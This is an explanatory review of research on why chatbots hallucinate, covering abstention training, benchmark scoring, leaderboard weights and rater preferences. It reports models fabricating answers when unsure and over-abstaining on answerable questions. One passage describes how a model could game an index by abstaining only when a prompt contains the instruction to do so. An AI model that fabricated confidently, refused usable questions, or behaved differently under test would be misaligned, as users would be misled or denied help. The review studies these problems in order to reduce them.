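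Zhang and colleagues say that the answer rates of models trained to abstain collapse into a narrow range. Their own tests of TruthRL fit that description, but other results don't. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5, Llama's abstention rate rose from 15.4% to 33.7% of questions, while Granite's went from zero to 100% over a smaller change in the reward. These trials suggest that developers can't predict the answer rate from the reward. A company would have to train a model several times to find an acceptable balance, and each attempt could produce a model that abstains too often to sell.

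### Leaving the decision to a separate program

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026 to train the model only for accuracy and let a separate program decide which answers to withhold. One such program samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree, using a measure called semantic entropy that researchers introduced in 2023. Another is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and is trained on answers marked right or wrong. Sampling requires more computation for every reply, while a probe adds little once the developer has trained it.

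The researchers tested three open models on three sets of factual questions and compared the methods at equal answer rates. With a probe, their approach had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. It beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, so its advantage over that method is modest. Its practical benefit is an adjustable threshold, which a developer could set separately for each customer.

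They also checked how well each method chose which questions to decline. The starting model had answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined incorrectly. Semantic entropy, applied to the starting model without further training, did about as well, at 84.6%. By this measure, about 15% of the abstentions under both methods were over-abstentions. A cruder signal, the probability that the model had assigned to its own words, scored only 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage over the starting model came from better answers.

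Training for accuracy often weakened the models' confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, which fits OpenAI's finding about GPT-4. When the researchers refitted a probe after training, it still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Most of the signal remained, but it was harder to read from what the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether this holds for larger models, or for models that search the web and carry out tasks.

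### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Some of the training that made models more capable also made them less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models with more than 35,000 questions on which they should have abstained. Some had false premises or no known answer. Others lacked essential information, such as a question that asks how much medicine a dog needs and gives the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers counted both "I don't know" and a request for the missing detail as abstentions.

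Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average in two models, compared with the ordinary models from which their developers had built them. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects of the training. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Letting a model reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Size made almost no difference to abstention among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

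Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and then on preferred answers improved abstention for most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, made abstention worse. Developers added this kind of training to improve mathematics and instruction-following, so the decline looks more like a side effect than a decision to make models guess. The choice of reward still caused it, just as Wei and colleagues' two-value reward caused abstention to disappear. Neither result suggests that the models had lost the ability to recognise doubtful questions.

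A simple instruction could remedy part of the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a standing instruction describing when to abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often without declining many more answerable questions. In a much smaller trial of 50 questions, Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told models to abstain if the supplied evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o's rate of answering when it should have abstained fell from 30% to zero, though it declined one of the ten answerable questions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from the first year of ChatGPT, errors fell from 50% to 6%. Early chatbots could therefore respond to an instruction to abstain, at least when the missing information should have been in the evidence they were given.

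Training on unanswerable questions doesn't necessarily reduce ordinary factual errors. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewarded a small model for declining unsolvable problems, with most of the reward reserved for correctly explaining what was missing. The model got better at both declining and explaining. But on solvable problems it received +1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". The break-even confidence on those problems is (−1 − 0) / (1 − 0), or −100%, so the model should always guess if it believes that an answer exists, even when it doesn't know the answer, such as a person's birthday.

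### Models that decline about half the questions

Some released models decline questions very often, which shows that developers could produce low answer rates even if they couldn't always choose them precisely. *HalluLens* (2025) tested models on factual questions that all have answers. Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate on the questions it answered, but it declined 56.77% of all the questions. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 mini declined 49.67% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.40%, while GPT-4.1 declined only 0.33%.

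These figures don't separate over-abstention from sensible abstention. *HalluLens* calls every abstention on an answerable question a "false refusal", even when the model would have got the question wrong. *KGHaluBench* also didn't ask the models what they would have said. Some of the abstentions were surely sensible, so 56.77% is an upper limit on Llama's over-abstention, and the true figure could be much lower.

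Comparing models gives only weak evidence. GPT-5 mini declined half the questions and described the wrong person or thing in 7.7% of its attempts. GPT-4.1 answered almost every question and made this mistake in 10.8% of its attempts. If the two models knew the same amount, declining half the questions would have made GPT-5 mini only slightly more reliable. But their knowledge probably differs, since GPT-4.1 is a larger model from an earlier generation and may recognise more names.

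### How many errors abstention could have removed

Research from 2022 and 2023 shows that early chatbots could have avoided some errors by abstaining, but it doesn't show what share. Anthropic's method needed several sampled answers and a further request for each question, and it made the remaining answers more accurate but still not reliable. OpenAI's finding on GPT-4 suggests that post-training made the model's confidence harder to use as a signal of when to abstain. The evidence from that period doesn't show how much of the problem was reluctance to abstain and how much was difficulty in abstaining well.

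The first methods for training models to decline questions prevented errors but lost too many correct answers. In Wei and colleagues' trial, R-Tuning removed about four-fifths of Qwen2.5-7B's errors but also more than half of its correct answers. A developer could have rejected that result without giving unusual weight to benchmark scores.

By 2025, the trade-off between avoiding errors and losing right answers was much better. Compared with training for accuracy alone, TruthRL removed about two-thirds of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and about a sixth of its right answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, it removed about four-fifths of the errors and a third of the right answers. If developers kept rewarding accuracy alone when this alternative was available, that choice could account for most of the errors that models like these made on questions like these.

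Even after TruthRL, about 40% of the answers that Llama attempted were wrong, and these remaining errors mark the technical limit. By Chow's rule, removing each additional error would have meant withholding a growing number of right answers. Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B show this tradeoff before any accuracy training, with semantic entropy used to choose which answers to withhold. The table converts their results into numbers per 100 questions. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google.

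| Test | Answered | Right | Wrong | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 63.5 | 14.6 | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 91% |
| TriviaQA | 46.0 | 44.5 | 1.5 | 97% |
| Natural Questions | 50.5 | 29.7 | 20.7 | 59% |
| Natural Questions | 17.4 | 14.4 | 3.1 | 82% |

On TriviaQA, cutting the number of answers from 78 to 60 removes about nine errors and eight or nine right answers. Cutting it further, to 46, removes fewer than four errors and more than ten right answers. A developer who considered an error as bad as a right answer is good would stop at around 60. Declining helps less on real search queries, where 18% of the answers are still wrong after the model has declined more than four-fifths of the questions. No change in incentives would have made this model, using this method, a reliable assistant that also answered most queries.

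These estimates come from small open models, and the tests contain many questions these models can't answer. A leading model gets more questions right, and its remaining errors may be harder to pick out, so the share of errors it could avoid by declining could be smaller. That share could also be larger if bigger companies can afford better confidence estimates. The trials support the first premise of the claim for models from 2024 onward, but they don't measure the share for ChatGPT or Claude.

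Incentives may partly explain the technical limit. TruthRL changed the reward within a standard method and required no new kind of model. Jha and colleagues trace the three-value reward to a proposal from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, yet researchers were still working out in 2026 why such training overshoots. If the companies with the largest research budgets had had more to gain from abstention, they might have solved that problem earlier.

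## Whether benchmarks punished abstention

The best-known argument that test scores discouraged abstention comes from OpenAI's September 2025 paper by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. It combines a proof about the errors that remain after pretraining with a survey of how prominent tests score "I don't know".

### From pretraining to test scores

The argument begins by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them from an error-free training text and half of them random errors. A language model can sort this pile by its own probabilities, putting the statements it considers likely enough with the valid ones and the rest with the errors. The researchers prove that

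error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration.

If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, no program could tell the right date from a wrong one better than by tossing a coin, so the first term is 2 × 50%, or 100%. The second term is below 1% because each person has 364 wrong birthdays, and pretraining keeps the third term small. A model that has learned to state birthdays by imitating text that states them will therefore get almost all such birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues add in their later paper that removing every error from the training text and including abstentions in it would not resolve most hallucinations.

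Some errors don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, avoided this mistake without abstaining. It spelled the word out letter by letter and found the single D.

Post-training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. But under plain accuracy scoring, the break-even confidence is zero, and the researchers prove that abstaining is never the best response, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right. Web search doesn't change this, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

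A special test for hallucination would reward a model that abstains when unsure, but the model would still score lower than one that guesses on all the tests that count only right answers. The researchers contrast this with a model that begins too many replies with "Certainly". A developer can correct that habit with a single test, because dropping the word hardly affects any other score.

### Ten benchmarks

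In June 2025, the researchers looked at four prominent leaderboards, which together used ten tests, to find out how common such scoring was. HELM Capabilities, from Stanford University, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, from the company Hugging Face, combined existing tests. The other two each ranked models on a test of their own.

| Test | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | None |
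| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects, multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed writing instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real chats | Partial |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks of mixed kinds | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | None |
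| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions in many fields | None |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. It uses a language model to mark each reply out of 10, and its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, which compares each model's stated confidence with its results, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

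The survey supports the second premise of the claim, that abstaining lowered benchmark scores, but it covers only what the leading leaderboards displayed. The full HELM suite contains hundreds of tests, and some accept "I don't know". In one, the model reads about a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and has to answer who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

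More importantly, most of the ten tests cover reasoning, programming or following instructions, where an uncertain attempt can be worth making. Jackson and colleagues say that code that might not work can still be useful, but that a model should never make up a fact. These tests could have increased factual hallucination only if models that learned to guess at mathematics or software problems also guessed more at questions about people and dates. Kirichenko and colleagues' trial of Tülu 3 suggests that this can happen, since reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made the model worse at abstaining.

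### Stating the penalty in the question

The researchers propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which makes *t* the break-even confidence. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% target, but its formula yields 3, which the later version gives.) A target of zero is equivalent to ordinary accuracy scoring, and the question can then include an instruction to make a best guess.

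Exams penalized wrong answers long before chatbots existed. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine penalize them or have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the rule before they start. Hallucination researchers, however, had mostly applied penalties during marking without telling the model, so developers had to choose one level of caution without knowing whether it suited the penalty. If every question includes a confidence threshold, the same model can do best on all of them by answering only when its confidence exceeds that threshold.

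The researchers also want these instructions added to tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, because another specialised hallucination test would be easy to ignore. The choice of target remains somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't set how much better each is than the next.

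### Two small OpenAI models

OpenAI illustrated the argument with results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions it released in 2024. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of them, while the older o4-mini answered nearly all. For the follow-up paper, Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini again, once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to guess if unsure, because only right answers earn credit. The table gives percentages of all questions.

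| Model and condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain questions | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, plain questions | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, instructed to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, instructed to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

On the 2025 figures, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy than the newer model but makes almost three times as many errors. It correctly answers 24% of the questions it attempts, against 46% for the newer model. A developer who saw only the accuracy column would conclude that OpenAI's small models had got slightly worse.

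*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that a change in accuracy can come from a change in ability or only in willingness to answer. In the repeat test, when both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, so its lower score without that instruction was due to caution rather than lesser ability.

The repeat test also shows how GPT-5-mini would have answered had it not abstained, which the trials of small open models could not show for a commercial product. Guessing added about 62 answers per 100 questions, of which about six were right. This assumes that the instruction to guess left the model's other answers unchanged. By abstaining, GPT-5-mini avoided 56 of the 77 errors it would otherwise have made per 100 questions, or 73%, and lost 27% of its right answers. At least one company had thus sold a model whose abstentions were highly selective. However, this small model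 can correctly answer only about a fifth of SimpleQA questions, and on everyday questions it would have far fewer errors to avoid.

### A trial with four leading models

The follow-up paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its main addition is an experiment on whether scoring would lead a developer to accept or reject a technique that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues chose a simple technique in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. The researchers tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models. The numbers of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's published scores, and all figures are per 100 questions.

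| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The technique removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. All four lost accuracy, so a developer who judged by accuracy would reject the technique for every model, while one who subtracted a point for each error would always accept it. GPT-5, for example, made about 30 fewer errors but gave seven fewer right answers.

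Scoring could explain these errors if developers held back such techniques to protect their accuracy figures. But a company could have had other reasons not to use this one. It takes three calls to the model for every answer, and the customer has to wait or pay for them.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the scoring rule printed in each question, which they call an open rubric. The technique now raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, they had changed the technique so that the model could not abstain and instead picked the better of its two answers. Accuracy rose by one or two points, but that gain came from having two attempts and doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowered scores. The comparison is fairer at higher penalties. With a penalty of one point, the technique raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.18 to 0.30 and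 Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55.

All four models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, unlike GPT-5 mini in the trial by Zong and colleagues, which hardly reacted to a larger penalty. Kalai and colleagues mostly described the stakes as a reward for abstaining, which may have helped, because GPT-5 mini had also responded to that part of the rule. The models were still far too confident without the technique. At penalties of three and nine points, each scored below zero, which is worse than if it had answered "I don't know" to every question.

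The researchers acknowledge another weakness of open rubrics, which is that chatbot users rarely say how sure the model should be before it answers. A model could do very well on these tests by following the stated rule and still guess freely in ordinary conversation.

### Whether developers trained for the scores

It is easy to establish how tests award points, but the claim also requires that developers shaped their models to earn those points. Kalai and colleagues write that "scores are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", from the choice of data to that of algorithms. They don't measure this or cite a case in which a company rejected a more cautious version of a model because of its score. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI in 2025, so they had seen development from the inside. Their explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, because it blames the conventions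 of a whole field.

The public evidence is circumstantial. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gives results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results for several of the same tests. The researchers also complain that developers often quote plain accuracy on SimpleQA, contrary to its creators' intent, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual review of the field, noted that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". Companies advertise accuracy, but the figures they announce may have had little influence on how they trained their models.

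When Wei and colleagues trained models with rewards for right answers and scored abstentions the same as errors, the models almost stopped abstaining. A company that trained on accuracy would therefore get a model that guesses, even if it didn't want one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that if the models that score answers during RLHF rate long, confident replies above accurate ones, training will produce detailed fabrications. The paper also notes that language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and often miss subtle factual errors, but it does not measure how much hallucination this causes.

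The behavior of released models also gives some evidence of how their developers set them. In the *Nature* experiment, the instruction to guess made almost no difference to the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 or Grok 4, because they were already answering nearly everything, as the argument predicts. But the same instruction raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 37% to 46%, and that of GPT-5-mini by about six points. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore released models that, by default, scored well below their potential on a prominent test. The pressure from benchmarks can't have been irresistible, and OpenAI's small model became more cautious before the leaderboard rules changed.

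Benchmarks may also reflect what developers already wanted, since companies choose which results to publish and sometimes write the tests themselves. If a company prefers a high answer rate because its customers do, it will advertise accuracy for the same reason. The score will then reflect that preference as much as it causes guessing. The experiments with scoring can't separate these two explanations.

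### Earlier tests that counted abstentions

Developers had ways to notice the problem long before 2025. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, contains questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Its human markers count a reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful and score informativeness separately. A model that declined every question would get full marks for truthfulness and none for informativeness, so anyone who used both scores could distinguish an abstention from an error.

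OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark sorts every reply into correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI already had this test when it released o4-mini in April 2025, and the model answered three-quarters of the questions incorrectly. The company must have had a way to see that the model was guessing.

This weakens the claim that developers were simply misled by their measurements. The version that Kalai and colleagues defend, in which a separate hallucination score has little influence when the main rankings don't include it, could still be right. OpenAI may also have seen the errors and wanted fewer of them, but not yet found a way to train a small reasoning model to abstain well. GPT-5-mini, released a few months later, suggests that the difficulty was temporary, but doesn't show whether a new method or a new priority resolved it.

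### How a leading index changed the incentive

Jackson and colleagues made the same diagnosis when they launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. They released 600 of its questions for developers to practise on. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, including some new ones but none of those 600.

AA-Omniscience now counts towards Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, in use in November 2026, which combines nine tests into a score out of 100. A model can earn up to 10 points for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and up to 5 more for a low hallucination rate on it. A rate of 20%, for example, earns 80% of those 5 points, or 4.

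Artificial Analysis publishes the weights without a worked example, but they can be applied to the thousand invented questions from earlier. The model is 95% confident in 400 of its answers, 60% confident in 300 and 15% confident in the other 300.

| Policy | Points for accuracy | Points for not hallucinating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 6.1 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Decline the 15% band | 5.6 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
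| Decline the 15% and 60% bands | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| Decline 300 questions at random | 4.2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Under plain accuracy, answering every question scores highest. With these weights, it scores about three points lower than declining the questions in the 15% band. That gap is substantial for a company that cares about its ranking. In June 2026, under an earlier version of the index, Anthropic led the next company by nearly five points.

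Most of the index still gives no credit for abstaining. HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, supplies another 10 points. Half of its questions test knowledge, and although each model must state its confidence, only right answers count towards the index. If the model in the example had the same three bands of confidence on HLE-Diamond and also declined to answer the questions in the lowest band, it would lose 45 right answers, or about 0.45 points. It would still be roughly 2.5 points better off overall.

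The remaining tests mainly involve programming, science and office work, and several are strictly pass or fail. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, lets a model give up on a task it considers impossible, but the instructions include "Do not use it to escape difficulty." One of the company's tests outside the index, on legal work, is much stricter about errors and gives no marks for a task if the result contains a material hallucination.

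A model might also learn to tell the tests apart, because the AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident and the HLE-Diamond prompt does not. A developer could earn nearly all the points on both by training a model to abstain when unsure if the prompt includes that instruction, and to guess otherwise. Users would then see little improvement unless they gave the same instruction.

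### Whether penalties lead to too much abstention

A penalty for errors could push developers towards models that decline questions they could usefully answer. In the example, though, declining the 60% band as well as the 15% band lowers the total on the index from 9.0 to 8.6, and declining everything lowers it to 5.0. The headline score of AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for each error, ranks these policies in the same order.

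A penalty of three points per error would instead favour declining the questions in both bands. The harm of a wrong answer varies between questions, so any single penalty will be wrong for many of them. This is one argument for stating the target each time.

The objection applies more strongly to how the index calculates its 5 points. Declining 300 questions at random raises the total from 6.1 to 6.8, although the remaining answers are no more reliable. The distortion is greatest for a model that never abstains. If it withholds one answer it is certain to get right, it loses 0.01 points for accuracy and gains about 0.013 for not hallucinating. Once the model has declined the questions in the 15% band, withholding a right answer loses more points than it gains.

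The headline score doesn't reward indiscriminate abstention. Declining 300 questions at random lowers the model's headline score from 210 points to about 147. Artificial Analysis could therefore remove this reward from the index by replacing the two separate components with the headline score.

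## Whether users prefer a wrong answer to none

Better benchmark scoring would do less to discourage guessing if the people whose ratings are used in post-training also preferred a guess to an admission of ignorance. Earlier research had mostly studied reactions to false answers and to refusals separately. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed the same people both kinds of response in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*.

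In February 2026 the researchers recruited 599 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw 18 everyday questions, such as whether tap water is safe to drink or what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance, but they appeared on screen as if a chatbot were typing them. Every question had three possible replies: a right answer, a false but believable version of it, and an abstention. Participants saw one of the three and rated their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5. If the reply was an answer, they also rated its accuracy.

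One group of participants saw no abstentions, and the other four groups saw either two or four. Two of those four groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", and the other two were also told that the system had found conflicting information or too little relevant information. In every group, half of the answers were right and half were wrong. The table shows average satisfaction. In the last column, the figures for the two groups with unexplained abstentions and the group with four explained ones are calculated from the other columns.

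| Group | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | All 18 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

Participants preferred wrong answers to abstentions even though they had doubts about the wrong answers. They rated the accuracy of wrong answers at about 3.1 on average, compared with 3.9 for right ones. Giving a reason raised the score of a rare abstention from 1.23 to 1.91 but had no statistically significant effect when participants saw four abstentions.

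The group that saw two explained abstentions was slightly less satisfied overall than the group that saw none (3.21 against 3.38), a difference that was only just statistically significant. It came from the low ratings participants gave the abstentions themselves, since they rated right and wrong answers about the same in every group.

### A break-even confidence below zero

These ratings can serve as the values of a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer in the formula for break-even confidence. For the group that saw two unexplained abstentions,

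p* = (1.23 − 2.98) / (3.75 − 2.98) = −2.27, or −227%.

With two explained abstentions, the figure is −138%. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on treating every step on the rating scale as equal in value. But p* is below zero in both cases, so a system trained only to maximise such ratings would never abstain.

Choosing better which questions to decline would not change this. In the experiment, two abstentions replaced, on average, one right answer and one wrong answer. If both explained abstentions had replaced wrong answers, average satisfaction would have been about 3.26, still below the 3.38 for a system that always answered. A model trained on these ratings alone would therefore guess even if its confidence signal perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones.

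However, participants did not learn which answers were false until the experiment was over. If they had discovered more than about 54% of the errors and given each one the lowest mark, 1, explained abstentions in the two-abstention group would have scored higher than wrong answers. For unexplained abstentions to score higher, participants would have had to discover more than about 88%.

Even if participants had discovered every error, the break-even confidence would have been only 33% with explained abstentions and 8% with unexplained ones. Someone who considers an error as bad as a right answer is good would want 50%. This gap is partly due to the rating scale. Participants gave unexplained abstentions almost the lowest possible mark, so they could not rate a harmful error much lower.

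Outside an experiment, people may discover few errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that users rarely check answers systematically and that a confident tone can make them overestimate an answer's reliability. They also tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated ones, although their trust usually falls if they check a reference and find it inaccurate. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kaate and colleagues in which people questioned a fictional person simulated by AI. The simulation invented answers to 52% of the questions it had no information to answer, and users accepted more than half of the invented answers.

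### Judging a reply and judging the system

At the end of the session, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the system as a whole on 13 items, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it seemed and whether they intended to use it in future. Participants who saw no abstentions rated their system 0.09 points higher than the others did, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from 0.10 points lower to 0.28 points higher. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of occasional abstentions on overall opinion, but not a small one.

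The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers. The researchers measured this need before the experiment by asking participants how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Among people well above average on this measure, the system that never abstained scored 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. These people were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating right answers 0.72 points more accurate than wrong ones, compared with 0.93 among people with a low need. A company that raised its answer rate to please such customers would give more guesses to the people least likely to notice the errors.

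Participants' stated opinions were also more favourable to abstention than their ratings of individual replies. They agreed strongly that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information (an average of 4.12 out of 5), and were almost exactly neutral on whether they would rather get some answer than none (3.03). RLHF relies on judgements of individual replies, so people who say they approve of abstention, and would be just as willing to use a system that sometimes abstains, could still give a developer thousands of judgements against it.

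### Why the experiment may misstate the dislike

The researchers assigned abstentions to questions regardless of difficulty, so half of the answers were wrong whether or not the system ever abstained. Participants were therefore right not to consider the abstaining systems' answers any more accurate. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that users do not automatically interpret caution as good judgement. A chatbot that declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong might earn more trust over time, but this experiment could not have detected that.

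The choice of questions may also have made abstentions look worse. A chatbot that can't say whether tap water is safe to drink seems broken, but users may be more forgiving when it can't give the birthday of an obscure academic. The abstentions also included no partial answer or suggestion of where else to look. And the participants had nothing at stake, since they received $2.94 whatever they believed.

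Other features of the study may have made the dislike of abstentions look milder than it would be in practice. Even the groups that saw the most abstentions saw them on only 22% of questions, whereas some released models declined about half of the questions on *HalluLens* and *KGHaluBench*. The researchers also created the false answers artificially, by having a model change important details of a right answer while keeping it believable. Real hallucinations may be more or less convincing.

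### From ratings to rewards

Nahar and colleagues warn that using preferences like these in RLHF could train a model to guess. They imagine a rater comparing two replies to a question about the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One gives the wrong answer, "State College", and the other says the system is not confident enough to answer. The rater may suspect the first reply is wrong and still choose it because it is at least an answer.

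Their own participants never made this choice, since each saw only one reply to each question, whereas RLHF raters usually compare two. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe the usual formula for the reward model, which is the model that learns to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score, and the predicted probability that raters choose reply A over reply B is

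1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1.1 points predicts that raters will choose A about 75% of the time.

Suppose that "I don't know" has a score of 0. If raters choose a right answer over it 95% of the time, a right answer scores about 2.94. If they also choose a wrong answer over it 75% of the time, a wrong answer scores about 1.10. The break-even confidence is then (0 − 1.10) / (2.94 − 1.10), or −60%, so the assistant should always guess. If raters instead choose "I don't know" over a wrong answer 75% of the time, a wrong answer scores −1.10 and the break-even confidence rises to 27%. Even with these raters, the assistant would answer when its confidence is between 27% and 50%, where it is probably wrong.

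This calculation assumes that the reward model can recognise a wrong answer. For an obscure birthday, the raters may not know the date and the reward model may not be able to identify it, in which case right and wrong dates get the same score. If dates in general score higher than abstentions, the assistant then maximises its score by giving a date, however unlikely that date is to be right. Ratings from people who can't check the facts therefore encourage guessing most on the questions where the assistant is most likely to be wrong.

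### The bias towards confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found early evidence that raters penalise refusals more than errors in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of people marked ten kinds of fault, such as repetition and factual errors, and a different group rated overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. People also agreed more often about whether a reply was a refusal than about whether it contained a factual error, perhaps because refusals are obvious and errors take work to find. However, the researchers counted every refusal of a reasonable request, whatever the reason, and used writing tasks rather than factual questions.

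In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to sound either authoritative or unsure. They checked a sample of the texts for errors and compared their findings with those of paid raters, who missed more factual errors when the text sounded authoritative. In the texts that sounded unsure, the researchers found fewer factual errors than usual, but the raters reported more than usual. A developer who relied on such raters to reduce errors could therefore penalise caution.

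Ratings of assertiveness and quality were also correlated, at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. Better answers may simply sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality ratings. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

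Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in training data, using several public collections of text pairs in which people had chosen the better text. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters thus preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, and were biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty. They chose texts that expressed doubt only 9% less often than plain ones.

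A reward model trained on these collections penalized doubt much more heavily. Zhou and colleagues used it to score ways of beginning an answer to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. If the scores follow the formula above, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Training may therefore have turned a slight dislike into a very strong one. But the test used openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them, and a reward model's scores may be unreliable for text so unlike its training data.

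Leng and colleagues gave reward models pairs of identical, complete answers, with a high confidence score added to one copy and a low score to the other. The models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when people had rejected the answer. The data used to train reward models seldom include stated confidence, so this preference may not come from raters.

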